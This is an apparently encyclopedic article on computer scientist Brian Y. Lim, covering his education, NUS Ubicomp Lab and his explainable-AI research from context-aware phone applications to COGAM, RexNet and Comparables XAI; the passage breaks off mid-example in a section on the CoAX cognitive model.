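# Brian Y. Lim: career and research on explainable AI

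## Education, academic posts and awards

Brian Y. Lim (in full, Brian Lim Youliang) is a computer scientist in Singapore who studies how artificial intelligence systems can explain their behaviour to the people who use them. He is an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he heads the NUS Ubicomp Lab. "Ubicomp" is short for ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into phones, watches, rooms and other everyday things. His NUS Computing staff biography, *Brian Lim Youliang*, lists explainable AI first among the lab's subjects, followed by human-computer interaction (how people use computers, and how to design for them), ubiquitous computing and applied machine learning. The lab applies this work mostly to healthcare, wellness and city planning. Lim teaches one course on machine learning and another on quantitative methods in human-computer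 interaction. His research needs both, since it usually involves building a model and then measuring how people interpret it.

### The problem he works on

Lim's doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2012), describes a mobile application that recognises when its owner is in a conversation and suppresses incoming calls. This is the standard example in his early work of a context-aware application, which is software that uses sensors to infer a person's situation and acts on it. If the application mistakes a radio for a conversation and silences an urgent call, the owner has no way of finding out why. Lim wrote that people in that position may come to mistrust the application or even abandon it.

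His remedy was intelligibility, meaning an application's ability to explain its behaviour to its user. Lim sorts explanations by the type of question they answer, because users want to know different things. A user might ask why a phone silenced a call, why it did not ring, what it would have done if they had been alone in the room, or how to make it let their daughter's calls through. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) uses eight such types. Lim usually used the word "intelligibility" in his doctoral work, but the more common term now is explainable AI (XAI), which covers methods that show people why an AI model gave a particular output or how it works in general.

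Suppose the same phone's model uses the loudness of nearby speech, the phone's own movement and the hour of the day. A programmer could write that model as a decision tree, a branching series of tests that each compare one input with a threshold. For example, if speech is louder than a certain level, the tree goes on to the next test, which silences the phone if it has moved less than a certain amount. The programmer could instead leave the model unchanged and score its inputs. Feature importance measures how much each input mattered to one prediction, but not in which direction. Speech might score 8 and movement 3. Feature attribution adds the sign, so speech gets +8 (towards the label "in conversation") and movement gets −3 (away from it). An owner who sees only the importance scores cannot tell that the movement was a reason to let the phone ring.

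Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. If a phone's decision about whether to ring is explained as "There was speech nearby", the explanation is easy to understand, but it is not faithful if the late hour was the deciding factor. Developers often cut the number of factors in an explanation to make it readable, which Lim says in NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* gives an oversimplified picture of the model. Understanding is separate from faithfulness, and one way to test it is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the AI will output for a given case. For example, the phone's owner could be asked whether it will ring next to a podcast at eleven at night. If the explanation taught the owner how the model works, the owner's predictions should improve.

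### Training and posts

Lim earned honourable mentions at the Singapore Physics Olympiad in 1999 and the International Physics Olympiad in 2000. He received a bachelor's degree in engineering physics from Cornell University in 2006, with a minor in computer science. Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) funded this degree with a National Science Scholarship in 2003 and his doctorate with another in 2007.

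He then spent a year at the Institute for Infocomm Research, an A*STAR institute, according to his student web page (Lim, 2009). The online bibliography *Brian Y. Lim* dates his first papers to 2007. They concern software that adapts to its surroundings, and one presents a "context-aware framework" for services that interact across several spaces, so his interest in context-aware computing seems to predate his doctorate. He became interested in explaining it at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he enrolled in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute in the autumn of 2007.

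His adviser there was Anind Dey, who had joined the institute's faculty in 2005. Carnegie Mellon University (2014) describes Dey's research as using sensors and mobile technology. Dey is now at the University of Washington. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, made him a Fellow in 2021 for work on ubiquitous computing and large-scale studies of behaviour, according to the bibliography *Anind K. Dey*. Lim and Dey published together from 2009 to 2013, and those papers contain most of Lim's doctoral research. Lim also spent the summer of 2009 as an intern at the Palo Alto Research Center in California, where he worked with Victoria Bellotti and Oliver Brdiczka on making it easier for collaborators to reach one another.

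Lim almost certainly finished his PhD in 2012, the year given by NUS Computing and a catalogue record of the thesis. The bibliography *Brian Y. Lim* dates the thesis to 2015, but by then he had moved on to other jobs. The later date may be the year a copy went online, though the bibliography includes no explanation for it.

The dates of those other jobs come from a single source, the entry *Brian LIM Youliang* in Coursalytics' directory of university teachers. It lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Fraunhofer USA's Center for Sustainable Energy Systems from 2012 to 2014, a scientist back at the Institute for Infocomm Research in 2014, and an assistant professor at NUS from 2016. His publications are consistent with the Fraunhofer job, since in 2014 and 2015 he co-wrote papers on how to build energy-management applications quickly and on how much electricity American households use for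 consumer electronics. The directory gives no end date for the 2014 institute job, so it is unclear whether he stayed there until NUS hired him.

NUS's biography of Lim does not give the dates of his appointment or his promotion to associate professor. He was an assistant professor by early 2018, and NUS Computing (2022) still gave him that title on 12 May 2022, so he was promoted after that date.

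### The lab, its collaborators and its workshops

Two of the lab's current doctoral students, Jingwen Bai and Yifan Zhang, describe their work on their websites. Bai joined in August 2024 after a master's degree at Peking University and co-authored two papers with Lim at CHI 2026, the leading conference in human-computer interaction. One paper is about how people can define the criteria a language model uses to evaluate writing, and the other is about explanations that users can edit. Zhang, who wants to make explanations easier to take in, has degrees in computer science and visual communication design from Donghua University.

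Wencan Zhang, an earlier member, co-wrote four of the sixteen publications that NUS selects for Lim's biography, as many as Dey, and was still a doctoral student when two of them came out in 2022. Danding Wang and Ashraf Abdul each co-wrote at least three. Some of the other regular co-authors worked with Lim on different subjects. Yunlong Wang's two papers are about helping online crowds come up with more varied ideas, and Yan Lyu's two are about visualising data.

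Google is one of the lab's outside funders, through a 2022 award. Lim has also led projects in larger NUS centres. In 2018 he was a principal investigator at the Biomedical Institute for Global Health Research and Technology and the Sensor-enhanced Social Media Centre, according to the biography he supplied for a workshop in Tokyo that March.

That workshop was the first in a series on "explainable smart systems", which Lim started with Alison Smith of the American company Decisive Analytics and Simone Stumpf of City, University of London. They held it at the ACM's conference on Intelligent User Interfaces. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had recently put out a call for work on explainable AI, and the manager of that programme, David Gunning, gave the keynote. In *ExSS 2018*, Lim, Smith and Stumpf (2018) listed questions for debate, some of which challenged their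 own line of work, such as whether explanations are always a good idea, and whether and when they can "hurt" the user experience. The programme had fifteen papers, including one by Lim and co-authors on explaining a system's output when the system has had to fill in missing data. Participants spent most of the day on practical exercises. Groups of three to five people took an example system from industry, worked out what was hard about explaining it, and then designed an explanation or a study to test one.

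The NUS Ubicomp Lab helped to organise the second workshop in 2019. By 2020 the series had merged with a separate one on algorithmic transparency, and *EXSS-ATEC* (Smith-Renner, Kuflik and colleagues, 2020) lists Lim among nine organisers, along with Alison Smith-Renner, formerly Alison Smith. As the group grew, the subject shifted. The 2021 theme was fairness and social justice, and several of the nineteen papers examined whether people affected by automated decisions see them as fair (Smith-Renner, Dodge and colleagues, 2021, *TExSS*). The 2022 theme was inclusivity and trust (Kuflik, Dodge and colleagues, 2022, *TExSS 22*). The call for papers for the 2023 meeting in Sydney kept that theme (Kleanthous, 2023, *ACM IUI 2023 Workshop*), and Lim was still an organiser.

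### Awards

Lim received his first research honour in 2009, early in his doctorate, when CHI nominated a paper he wrote with Dey and Daniel Avrahami for its best long paper award, placing it in the top 5%. The paper reported experiments on whether Why and Why Not explanations help people understand a context-aware system. In 2016 he received an Outstanding Mentor Award from a Singaporean science mentorship programme.

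In 2020 the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* (IMWUT) gave Lim his next research prize, a Distinguished Paper Award, for a study of walking that had little to do with explaining AI to its users. He wrote it with Judy Kay of the University of Sydney and Weilong Liu, a master's graduate of NUS. Six papers from the 2019 volume won the award. NUS Computing's *Assistant Professor Brian Lim wins Distinguished Paper Award at UbiComp 2020* (2020) puts the number of papers in the volume at 161, while the NUS staff biography puts it at 166. By either count, fewer than 4% won.

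The study used data from the National Steps Challenge, a programme in which Singapore's Health Promotion Board offers people prizes for walking more. The researchers had daily step counts for 140,000 people over 305 days, a total of 74 billion steps. The average was only about 1,700 steps per person per day, so a large share of the days must have had few or no recorded steps. Lim and his co-authors grouped people by their patterns of activity and found 16 segments. "Hop-On Hop-Off" users, for instance, alternated between active days and breaks of more than a week with under 500 steps a day. Women walked less per day than men but stayed in the challenge longer. Younger people, unlike older people, avoided walking in the heat. The team then trained one model to predict from the first few weeks who would stay active, and a second, interpretable model to find out why. People who kept up 10,000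 steps a day after winning all three prizes had typically walked 15,000 to 20,000 a day for a week or two to win the second, then eased off and taken their time over the third. Those who rushed through all three tended to drop out or slow down. NUS Computing takes this as a sign that easing off helped people form a habit, but steadier people may pace themselves and keep walking anyway. Step counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

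On 30 April 2022, NUS Computing (2022) announced that Lim and Wencan Zhang had won a Best Paper Award at CHI, which goes to the top 1% of papers. Their paper drew on the psychology of perception to explain, for example, why an AI model classed a voice as happy and not sad. On 12 May, Lim received a Google Research Scholar Award, which supports professors early in their careers. According to NUS Computing, he was the first Singaporean to receive one. His award funds research on making AI both explainable and private. These aims can conflict because an explanation reveals something about the data behind a prediction. In 2021, Lim had co-written a paper on how attackers could use explanations to reconstruct a model's inputs.

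The latest honour listed in his NUS biography is the 2022 CHI award. The list omits his Google award from the same year, so it may also be missing later awards.

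## Doctoral research on applications that explain themselves

In his doctoral research, Lim studied whether people understand and trust a context-aware application more if it can explain itself. He found out what people want to ask such applications, built software that helps programmers supply the answers, and measured how the answers affected people's understanding of and trust in applications of varying reliability. The applications, from around 2010, took readings from a phone's sensors and made decisions with hand-written rules or small statistical models, so the results concern software much simpler than today's AI models.

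### The question types

Four question types are central to the thesis: Why, Why Not, What If and How To. In a Why Not question, the user names the result they expected instead.

Suppose speech and movement are each measured on a scale of 0 to 100, and the phone's decision tree silences a call only if speech is above 50 and movement is below 20. Someone calls while speech is at 70 and movement is at 5, so the phone stays silent. A programmer can read all four answers off the tree.

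| Question | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the phone silence the call? | Speech was above 50 and movement was below 20. | The branches the phone followed |
| Why did it not ring? | Speech was not at or below 50, and movement was not at or above 20. | The failed conditions on the branches that end in ringing |
| What if speech had been at 10? | It would have rung. | A fresh run of the tree with the new reading |
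| How can I get it to ring? | Keep speech at 50 or below, or movement at 20 or above. | Every branch that ends in ringing |

The Why Not and How To answers are similar here, but they differ more when only one condition fails. Suppose speech drops to 30 while the phone lies still, so the next call rings. The answer to "Why did the phone not silence the call?" is only that speech was too quiet. The answer to "How can I get it to silence calls?" includes both conditions, because the tree requires both, and the owner has to work out which one was not met.

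These explanations can refer only to the model's inputs. The tree doesn't test who is calling, so a parent who wants a daughter's calls to get through can learn only how to make every call ring. The explanations are more helpful when the phone mistakes a radio for a conversation, because the Why answer includes loud speech and the radio is an obvious source of it.

### Which answers help, and which ones people want

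Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared the question types in a controlled study with more than 200 participants, which they presented at CHI in 2009. Participants saw examples of a system's operation. Each group also got either one type of automatically generated explanation (Why, Why Not, How To or What If) or none. The researchers then tested how well participants understood the system and asked how much they trusted it.

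In the 2009 experiment, Why explanations gave people a better understanding of the system and stronger feelings of trust. People who got Why Not explanations understood it less well, although they still performed adequately. That gap is a little surprising because the two types share so much information. One possible reason is that a Why Not answer describes conditions that failed, which the reader has to reverse to work out the rule. A participant in a later study by Lim and Dey complained about the "excessive use of negatives". The 2009 experiment had people learn a system from prepared examples, which is easier to control than daily use but leaves out the annoyance of missing a real call.

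People who can benefit from an explanation may still not want it. In a separate study the same year, Lim and Dey used scenarios about four real-world applications to examine what information people want. In one experiment, they asked participants what they would want to know. In another, they asked participants whether particular types of information would satisfy them. Demand for information varied with circumstances such as whether the application had behaved appropriately and how much was at stake. Participants also asked a wider range of questions than existing systems could answer. Lim and Dey describe one such system that controlled office appliances and showed its sensor values and decision model, and another that sorted email and answered only Why and Why Not questions.

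### The Intelligibility Toolkit

Answering the full range of questions takes a good deal of programming, because the developer must extract explanations from the application's decision model, and the method differs by kind of model. Lim and Dey's Intelligibility Toolkit, published in 2010, extracted explanations from four common kinds: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which combine the evidence from separate inputs into a probability) and hidden Markov models (which infer a changing situation from a sequence of readings).

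The toolkit generated eight types of explanation. Besides the four above, these were What (the application's current conclusion), Inputs (the readings behind that conclusion), Outputs (the conclusions the application could have reached), and Certainty (the application's confidence). The toolkit could also shorten an explanation and present it as text or graphics.

Rules are the simpler case. Lim and Dey used the toolkit in Laksa, a prototype that tells a person's contacts whether she is available, semi-available or unavailable. It considers her place, motion, schedule and phone ringer, the sounds around her, and who is asking. One rule makes her unavailable if she is in her office and the phone picks up talking. The explanations follow from the rules in these steps:

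1. For Why, find the rule whose conditions all hold and return them: she is in her office, and there is talking.
2. For Why Not, take the rules for the status the user asked about and return the conditions that fail. If she is in the office with music on, she is not unavailable because the sound is not talking.
3. For How To, return the rules for a status in full, whatever the current readings are.
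4. For What If, let the user change the inputs and run the rules again, leaving her real status alone.

The "available" status was harder to explain because it had no rule of its own. In the version that Lim and Dey tested, six rules defined the other two statuses, and Laksa treated every remaining case as available. To explain why someone was available, the software had to show that all six rules failed, which may be why some explanations listed nine reasons.

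Laksa's sound recogniser was a naive Bayes classifier, which has no rules to read out. It chose between talking, music and ambient noise using features of the sound, such as how much of it was silence and how much the pitch varied. The classifier treats these features as independent once the kind of sound is known, so the odds of music against talking are a simple product:

odds of music = (how common music is ÷ how common talking is) × (likelihood of feature 1 under music ÷ likelihood under talking) × the same ratio for each further feature

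Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term per feature. Suppose music and talking are equally likely beforehand. The observed amount of silence is four times as likely under music as under talking, and the observed pitch purity is three times as likely, but the observed pitch fluctuation is twice as likely under talking. The odds are then 4 × 3 ÷ 2, or 6 to 1 in favour of music. In base-2 logarithms, silence contributes +2, pitch purity about +1.6 and pitch fluctuation −1. If ambient noise is ruled out, the classifier's certainty that the sound is music is 6/7, or about 86%.

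Laksa used those signed terms to answer the question "Why isn't this talking?", drawing them as bars with evidence for talking on one side and evidence against it on the other. This would now be called a feature attribution, and it is faithful because the terms add up to the model's log odds. Laksa simplified the chart by grouping features that were too technical to describe to ordinary users as "hidden features".

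How To explanations are less exact for naive Bayes than for a decision tree. A decision tree has thresholds, but in naive Bayes a strong reading on one feature can make up for a weak reading on another, so no single value guarantees the result. Laksa showed the average readings for the sound in question. One participant compared a pitch purity of 29 with the average of 34 for music, found it "just about right" and accepted that his friend was listening to music. He had checked that the sound was typical of music, which doesn't establish that the classifier had to classify it as music.

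### Laksa on campus

The toolkit could produce explanations, but Lim and Dey did not yet know how to present them so that people could use them. They recruited 13 people, one of whom left after the training exercise, and spent about two and a half hours with each. Only one participant had training in a computing-related field. Participants acted out situations around a university campus, such as riding a stationary bicycle or crouching for a book in a library when the phone rang. They thought aloud as they used Laksa on a tablet to find out what had happened. The researchers used prerecorded sensor readings, which let them decide when Laksa would make a mistake.

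Participants used explanations most when Laksa did something unexpected. Some picked Why instinctively. When participants checked on a friend, they mostly looked at the inputs and made up a story about what the friend was doing. They often asked How To when Why Not would have given them a shorter answer, and this sometimes misled them. In the library exercise, Laksa had wrongly placed one woman in her office. She looked up the conditions for being semi-available, saw "Place = Library" among them, and concluded that Laksa had located her correctly.

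Several people also complained about the long lists of reasons, and most paid attention to only one to three features of motion or sound. Some settled on a single factor and ignored the rest. One man was sure that being at the office made his friend unavailable, although the rule also required talking, and he kept looking for evidence of this until the experimenter helped him.

Certainty was popular because it was a single number, but people did not always interpret it well. One participant accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laksa reported 93% certainty, when the friend was actually in a meeting. The same man saw that Laksa rated his squatting as 67% standing and 33% cycling, and decided that cycling "is kind of like squatting". Another participant did better with the numbers. He saw that Laksa gave talking an 8% chance, began to doubt its answer of music, and hesitated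 to call.

Lim and Dey recommended giving much shorter explanations at first and letting people ask for more. That would not help someone who does not know which question to ask, a problem one participant said she had. In *Why these Explanations?* (2019), Lim, Yang and colleagues later worked on matching question types to people's goals.

The library exercise also suggests that explanations do not always build trust. All five participants who did it blamed Laksa for letting the call through once they saw that it had their status wrong. The explanations then showed them that the cause was imprecise location sensing, with the library and the office close together. Three people forgave Laksa because they now understood how hard the task was. The other two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected it to find a position indoors as precisely as a GPS device. Lim and Dey therefore called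 explanations a "double-edged sword". Five people are far too few to say which reaction is more common, but their responses show that the same explanation can raise or lower trust depending on what a person expects of the technology.

### Applications that are unsure of themselves

In 2011, Lim and his adviser also published a large controlled study that measured this effect directly. They hypothesized that explanations could harm an application that is very uncertain of its actions. Earlier experiments with a context-aware phone gave some reason to expect the opposite, since displaying the system's confidence had increased users' trust.

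The study used one application that responded to location and another that responded to sound. Lim and Dey varied how certain the applications were and examined how explanations affected people's understanding and impressions of them. Explanations improved impressions when certainty was high, but harmed them when the application behaved appropriately but showed low certainty.

This could happen with the phone that silences calls. Suppose a call comes in while its owner is in a meeting, and the phone correctly stays silent. Without an explanation, the owner sees a phone that works. An explanation showing that the phone was only 55% sure there was a conversation, and came close to ringing, would make it look worse even though it did the same thing.

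So explaining does not always build trust, even when the application has done the right thing. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the claim, though "harm" here means a worse impression of the application, and the user may be no worse off. If the phone is right only 55% of the time when it reports 55% certainty, an owner who becomes wary has learned something true and useful. But if the phone is nearly always right in such cases, its certainty score is too low and it loses trust it deserves. Researchers cannot tell these two situations apart from users' impressions unless they also compare the scores with how often the application is right.

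A developer could protect the good impression by explaining the decision and leaving out the certainty. However, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a prediction when the model is highly uncertain may give people false confidence in it. Its example is LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. LIME doesn't account for how unsure the original model was. Its explanations are also uncertain, because the ranking of the features can change with random noise and with the number of inputs that LIME samples. Laksa's explanations did not have this second problem, because the toolkit derived them from the rules or probabilities that the application actually used.

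In his thesis, Lim concludes that people are willing to use "well-designed" explanation features, and that using them can improve understanding and trust. This conditional claim is consistent with the 2011 result that an uncertain application can lose users' goodwill by explaining itself. Developers of such applications still need to improve the sensing, because a better explanation would still show users that a guess was, for example, only 55% certain.

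## Explanations designed from theories of human reasoning

After his doctorate, Lim broadened his research from applications that sense their surroundings to machine learning in general. He and Dey had based their designs on which explanations people said they wanted, while much of his later work starts from what psychologists know about how people reason, read charts and perceive things.

### A map of research on explanation

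Lim and four colleagues first surveyed what other fields knew about explanation, in a CHI 2018 literature analysis titled *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018). They chose 104 papers from their own expertise and found 261 by searching a database for terms such as "interpretable" and "black box". Removing irrelevant papers left 289 core papers, and the team then collected 12,412 papers that cite them. They used software to draw all of these as a network, with core papers placed close together if many of the same papers cite them. They identified 28 clusters and grouped them into nine research communities. They also used topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together, to see what different parts of the network were about.

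Context-aware computing, Lim's earlier field, was closely related to research on recommender systems and intelligent agents. Newer work on fair algorithms and interpretable machine learning was developing mostly separately from these fields, with few links even to the expert systems that explained medical advice in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers on intelligent and context-aware systems usually tested their ideas in studies with users, while the newer groups mostly used standard datasets and drew little on cognitive psychology.

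Abdul and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-picked papers may have biased the map. But the selection did not entirely determine the map, since they had also picked papers on how people learn to use software, and those ended up far from the centre.

They used these gaps to set an agenda for researchers in human-computer interaction. They called for testing explanations on people, with real data and complex models, and for drawing on psychology to make explanations easier to interpret. They also proposed letting users explore a system's behaviour instead of giving them one fixed message. Another theme was the shift from winning one user's trust to holding institutions accountable, which Lim's later designs mostly do not address.

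### From reasoning errors to explanation features

In 2019, Danding Wang, Qian Yang, Ashraf Abdul and Lim took up the psychological part of this agenda in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. They argue that developers should choose an explanation because it supports a known way of reasoning or counters a known error, not because the technique is popular.

Their framework links how people should reason, and how they actually do, to what explainable AI can generate and how it can help. Its main model of good reasoning is the scientific method, in which a person forms a hypothesis, works out what else would be true if it were right, and looks for evidence against it. People often take intuitive shortcuts instead, which are faster but can fail when someone is tired, rushed or overconfident.

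One such failure is anchoring, in which a first impression makes someone settle on an answer too early. Suppose a doctor in intensive care sees low blood pressure and decides that the patient is in shock. A careful doctor would ask what else could cause the same reading, but an anchored one stops looking. The framework takes two remedies from the medical literature and matches them to explanation features:

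- **Check whether the findings also fit other diagnoses.** The AI can show feature attributions for several diagnoses side by side. The doctor may then notice that low blood pressure also counts towards a heart attack.
- **Imagine that the diagnosis has turned out to be wrong, and work out why.** The AI can show which small changes in the readings would change its prediction, or let the doctor alter them and see. If a slight rise in blood pressure is enough to rule out shock, the doctor has a reason to keep other diagnoses open.

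A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look only for readings that fit it, which is a form of confirmation bias. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the patient's readings and their attributions before the diagnosis. This reverses Lim's earlier advice to start with a short answer.

The team built a diagnostic tool for intensive care around these ideas. They trained its model on real hospital records to predict diagnoses from a patient's first 24 hours of vital signs. The model used 833 inputs, but the screen mostly grouped them under the 17 vital signs they came from. Fourteen clinicians, with an average of 2.9 years' experience, each spent about half an hour diagnosing one or two patient cases while thinking aloud.

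Most of the clinicians avoided the AI's prediction until they had made their own diagnosis, then used the AI to look for alternatives, as the framework intends. One wanted to form his own ideas first "instead of being influenced by system prediction". The exception was a clinician who saw that the AI was accurate on his first case, started the second from its predictions, and got the diagnosis wrong. One clinician found the attributions contradictory because systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed a heart-attack prediction in opposite directions. Several wanted to check examination notes or heart recordings, even though the model did not use them.

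It remains unknown whether the tool prevents errors. Wang and colleagues did not measure diagnostic errors or compare the tool with one that gave no explanations. Most participants were also wary of the AI from the start, so they might have kept an open mind without the tool's help.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) cites the framework as part of an emerging research community that brings psychology, design and social perspectives to explainable AI. Two of the framework's creators, Abdul and Lim, criticize it in *COGAM* (2020), written with von der Weth and other colleagues. They point out that the framework helps designers choose explanations but does not tell them how to tune one to a particular human limit. *COGAM* does this for one such limit, the mental effort of reading a chart.

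### COGAM: charts that take less effort to read

COGAM combines two kinds of model that people can read as charts. A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by fixed weights and adds up the results, so a simple bar chart can show all of it. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead:

predicted price = starting value + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

A curve lets an eighth room add more to a house's price than a fourth room. GAMs are usually more accurate, but the reader has to study a grid of line graphs. COGAM keeps the most informative curves, turns others into bars and drops the rest.

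To decide how far to simplify, the team measured effort by counting "visual chunks". In an interview with NUS Computing, Lim compared these to the groups of digits people use to remember a telephone number. The chunks in a curve are the sections between its turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three.

The researchers then timed 305 people as they studied and memorised charts. On a logarithmic scale of reading time, each chunk of a curve added 0.039, each straight line graph 0.071 and each bar 0.048. A three-chunk curve therefore adds about 0.117, and replacing it with a bar cuts that by more than half. The fitted model explained only about a third of the variation in reading times, so it only roughly predicts how much effort any one reader will need.

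The software produces many candidate charts by removing the least informative features, straightening the curves that are already nearly straight, and penalising bends in the others. A developer can then choose a simple chart for a music app or a more detailed one for doctors. Here the chart shows the entire simplified model, so simplifying it makes the model less accurate. If the chart instead approximated a more complex AI, simplifying it would make it less faithful to that AI.

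Abdul and colleagues tested COGAM on Boston house prices. With this data, they could find a version of COGAM about as accurate as the full GAM and about as easy to read as the linear model, which they describe as the best case for their method. Of 1,858 people who attempted the study, 398 passed a test of chart reading, although the three groups listed in the paper add up to only 381. Each person studied one type of chart, redrew parts of it from memory, and then, with the chart back in view, calculated how much the price would change if one factor changed.

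People read and remembered COGAM's chart about as well as the linear model's, and better than the GAM's. Their own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. When they calculated price changes, they did best with the GAM, less well with COGAM and worst with the linear model. One COGAM user complained of having to do "a large portion of the math" with the bars. So COGAM lowered effort without making the model much less accurate, but people calculated less accurately with it than with the full GAM.

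Only about one in five people screened could read the charts well enough to take part, and the team concluded that most lay users are not qualified to interpret such explanations. Five years later, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* addressed the same problem by examining how features such as the number of kinks in a curve affect mental effort.

### Explaining the emotion in a voice

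Wang and colleagues had warned that much of their framework might not apply to AI that recognises patterns in images or sounds. People do not usually need to reason to hear that someone is sad. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) therefore used a theory of perception in which people select part of what they sense, organise it into cues, and interpret those cues by comparing them with what they know. For example, someone looking at a cat notices its face, picks out the ears and eyes, and judges them to be more like a cat's than a dog's.

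Their model, RexNet, names the emotion in a recorded voice and explains the result in similar stages:

1. It makes a first guess and finds the moments that mattered most. To explain why a voice is happy and not sad, it multiplies each moment's importance for "happy" by one minus its importance for "sad". A moment that scores 0.8 for happy and 0.9 for sad falls to 0.08, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.1 keeps 0.72.
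2. It measures six cues with everyday names: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and pauses.
3. It generates the same sentence in the same voice with a different emotion, so that the user can hear the contrast.
4. It labels each cue as higher, lower or similar in the original, and uses the differences together with its first guess to make a final prediction.

A user can then learn that the voice is louder and higher than a sad version would be, with fewer pauses.

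Zhang and Lim trained RexNet on 7,356 clips of actors expressing eight emotions. Its initial prediction was right 79.5% of the time, and its final prediction, made after comparing the cues, was right 78.5% of the time. A basic network without the explanation modules reached 75.7%. NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022) presents 75.7% as the state of the art, but that figure comes from the team's own baseline.

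The generated voices were a bigger problem, because a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Zhang and Lim judged them too poor for people to use, so in the user studies they instead played real recordings of the same actor saying the same words with another emotion. They also chose cases in which the AI was right and its explanations made sense.

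In the first study, 14 people thought aloud as they judged emotions. Some already imagined how a neutral version would sound, which suggests that the comparison came naturally to them. The coloured bar marking important moments was less successful, and one person mistook it for a graph of changes in tone. In a controlled study with 175 people, hearing the alternative version helped and adding the cues helped further, but highlighting important moments did not. These results support the kinds of explanation that helped more than they support RexNet's ability to produce them.

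Lim told NUS Computing that current AI systems are either "silent partners" that explain nothing or technical "geeks" that speak in jargon. He said people want colleagues who can explain their thinking in relatable terms and should expect the same of "our AI colleagues". He also said that a machine that thinks more like a human performs better. RexNet supports that claim only modestly, since its accuracy rose by about four percentage points on one set of actors' recordings and fell slightly in the step that compares cues.

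Lim has also worked on cases where explanations mislead or reveal too much. Blurring an image makes a model's predictions less accurate and its explanatory heatmaps less faithful. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) describes a retrained network whose heatmaps were up to 224% more faithful than an ordinary network's. One use is for wearable cameras, whose owners may blur pictures to protect privacy. But attackers can use explanations to reconstruct a model's inputs, a risk described in Lim's 2021 paper, so better heatmaps might partly undo the blur's protection.

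### Comparables XAI: explaining a price through similar cases

Lim's more recent work returns to comparison, this time with numbers. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from property valuers, who estimate a house's value by adjusting the prices of similar houses for their differences. A valuer might add a fixed amount for each extra square foot, but the value of extra space may depend on how large the house already is. Comparables XAI instead takes its adjustments from the AI model, following the model's predictions in small steps from the similar house to the one being valued.

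In an example from the paper, the similar house sold for $600,000:

| Change to the similar house | Adjustment | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second house sold for $710,000 and came to $662,300 after adjustment. The tool averages the two results, giving slightly more weight to the more similar house, to get $620,200. The steps also let a user question the AI. For instance, $44,800 seems a lot for being 0.05 miles closer to downtown.

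The software chooses the steps by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties. One is for departing from the AI's predictions. The others are for changing many features at once, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction and taking uneven steps. These four make the path easier to follow but less faithful to the AI's predictions. In the example, the AI's own predictions for the first similar house and the house in question differ by $49,800, but the steps add up to a fall of $29,300.

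Even so, in tests on house prices the stepwise method was more faithful to the AI than unadjusted examples, a linear regression or simple linear adjustments, and it was closest to the actual prices. Zhang and colleagues then gave 330 people one of the four kinds of explanation and asked them to estimate house prices or salaries as a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Participants with stepwise adjustments gave narrower ranges, with midpoints closer to the true value. Errors fell when the number of similar cases went from one to two but rose between three and four, perhaps because there was too much to compare.

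The study asked people to estimate the true value, not the AI's prediction, so it is good evidence that the explanations improve decisions but weaker evidence that they help people understand the AI. Participants rated the four kinds broadly similarly for helpfulness and ease of use. In an earlier study with 25 students, some found the full set of steps overwhelming and kept it closed once they trusted the adjusted prices.

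Five property professionals also reviewed the design. They liked seeing one feature change at a time, which matched how they work. One objected that the houses along the path are imaginary and have no market price, so basing each adjustment on the one before could add uncertainty to a real valuation.

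## Modelling how people use explanations, and letting them edit the AI's rules

Lim found in 2011 that explanations can harm people's impression of an uncertain application. Several controlled studies have since found that explanations do little for the people who read them, or make their decisions worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was worth following. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

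Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out in *CoAX* that researchers have mostly guessed at the reasons for such failures. One team suspected poor explanations or forgotten examples, and another blamed "confusion". They built CoAX to find the faulty reasoning itself. It is a cognitive model, a computer simulation of the mental steps, memory limits and errors behind a person's decisions.

### CoAX: simulating the person who reads the explanation

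The team first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted an AI's output (forward simulation). In one version, the AI sorted wines into two types using five inputs, such as alcohol and acidity. Students reasoned differently depending on what they saw:

- **No explanation.** They picked a few inputs that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest.
- **Importance scores.** Some recalled past cases with similar values on the highest-scoring inputs. Others guessed which way each input pushed and added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which is a mistake because an input's importance depends on its value.
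- **Signed attributions.** They all added up the scores for each type, often counting only the longest bars.

For example, suppose the AI labels a wine Type 1 for these reasons:

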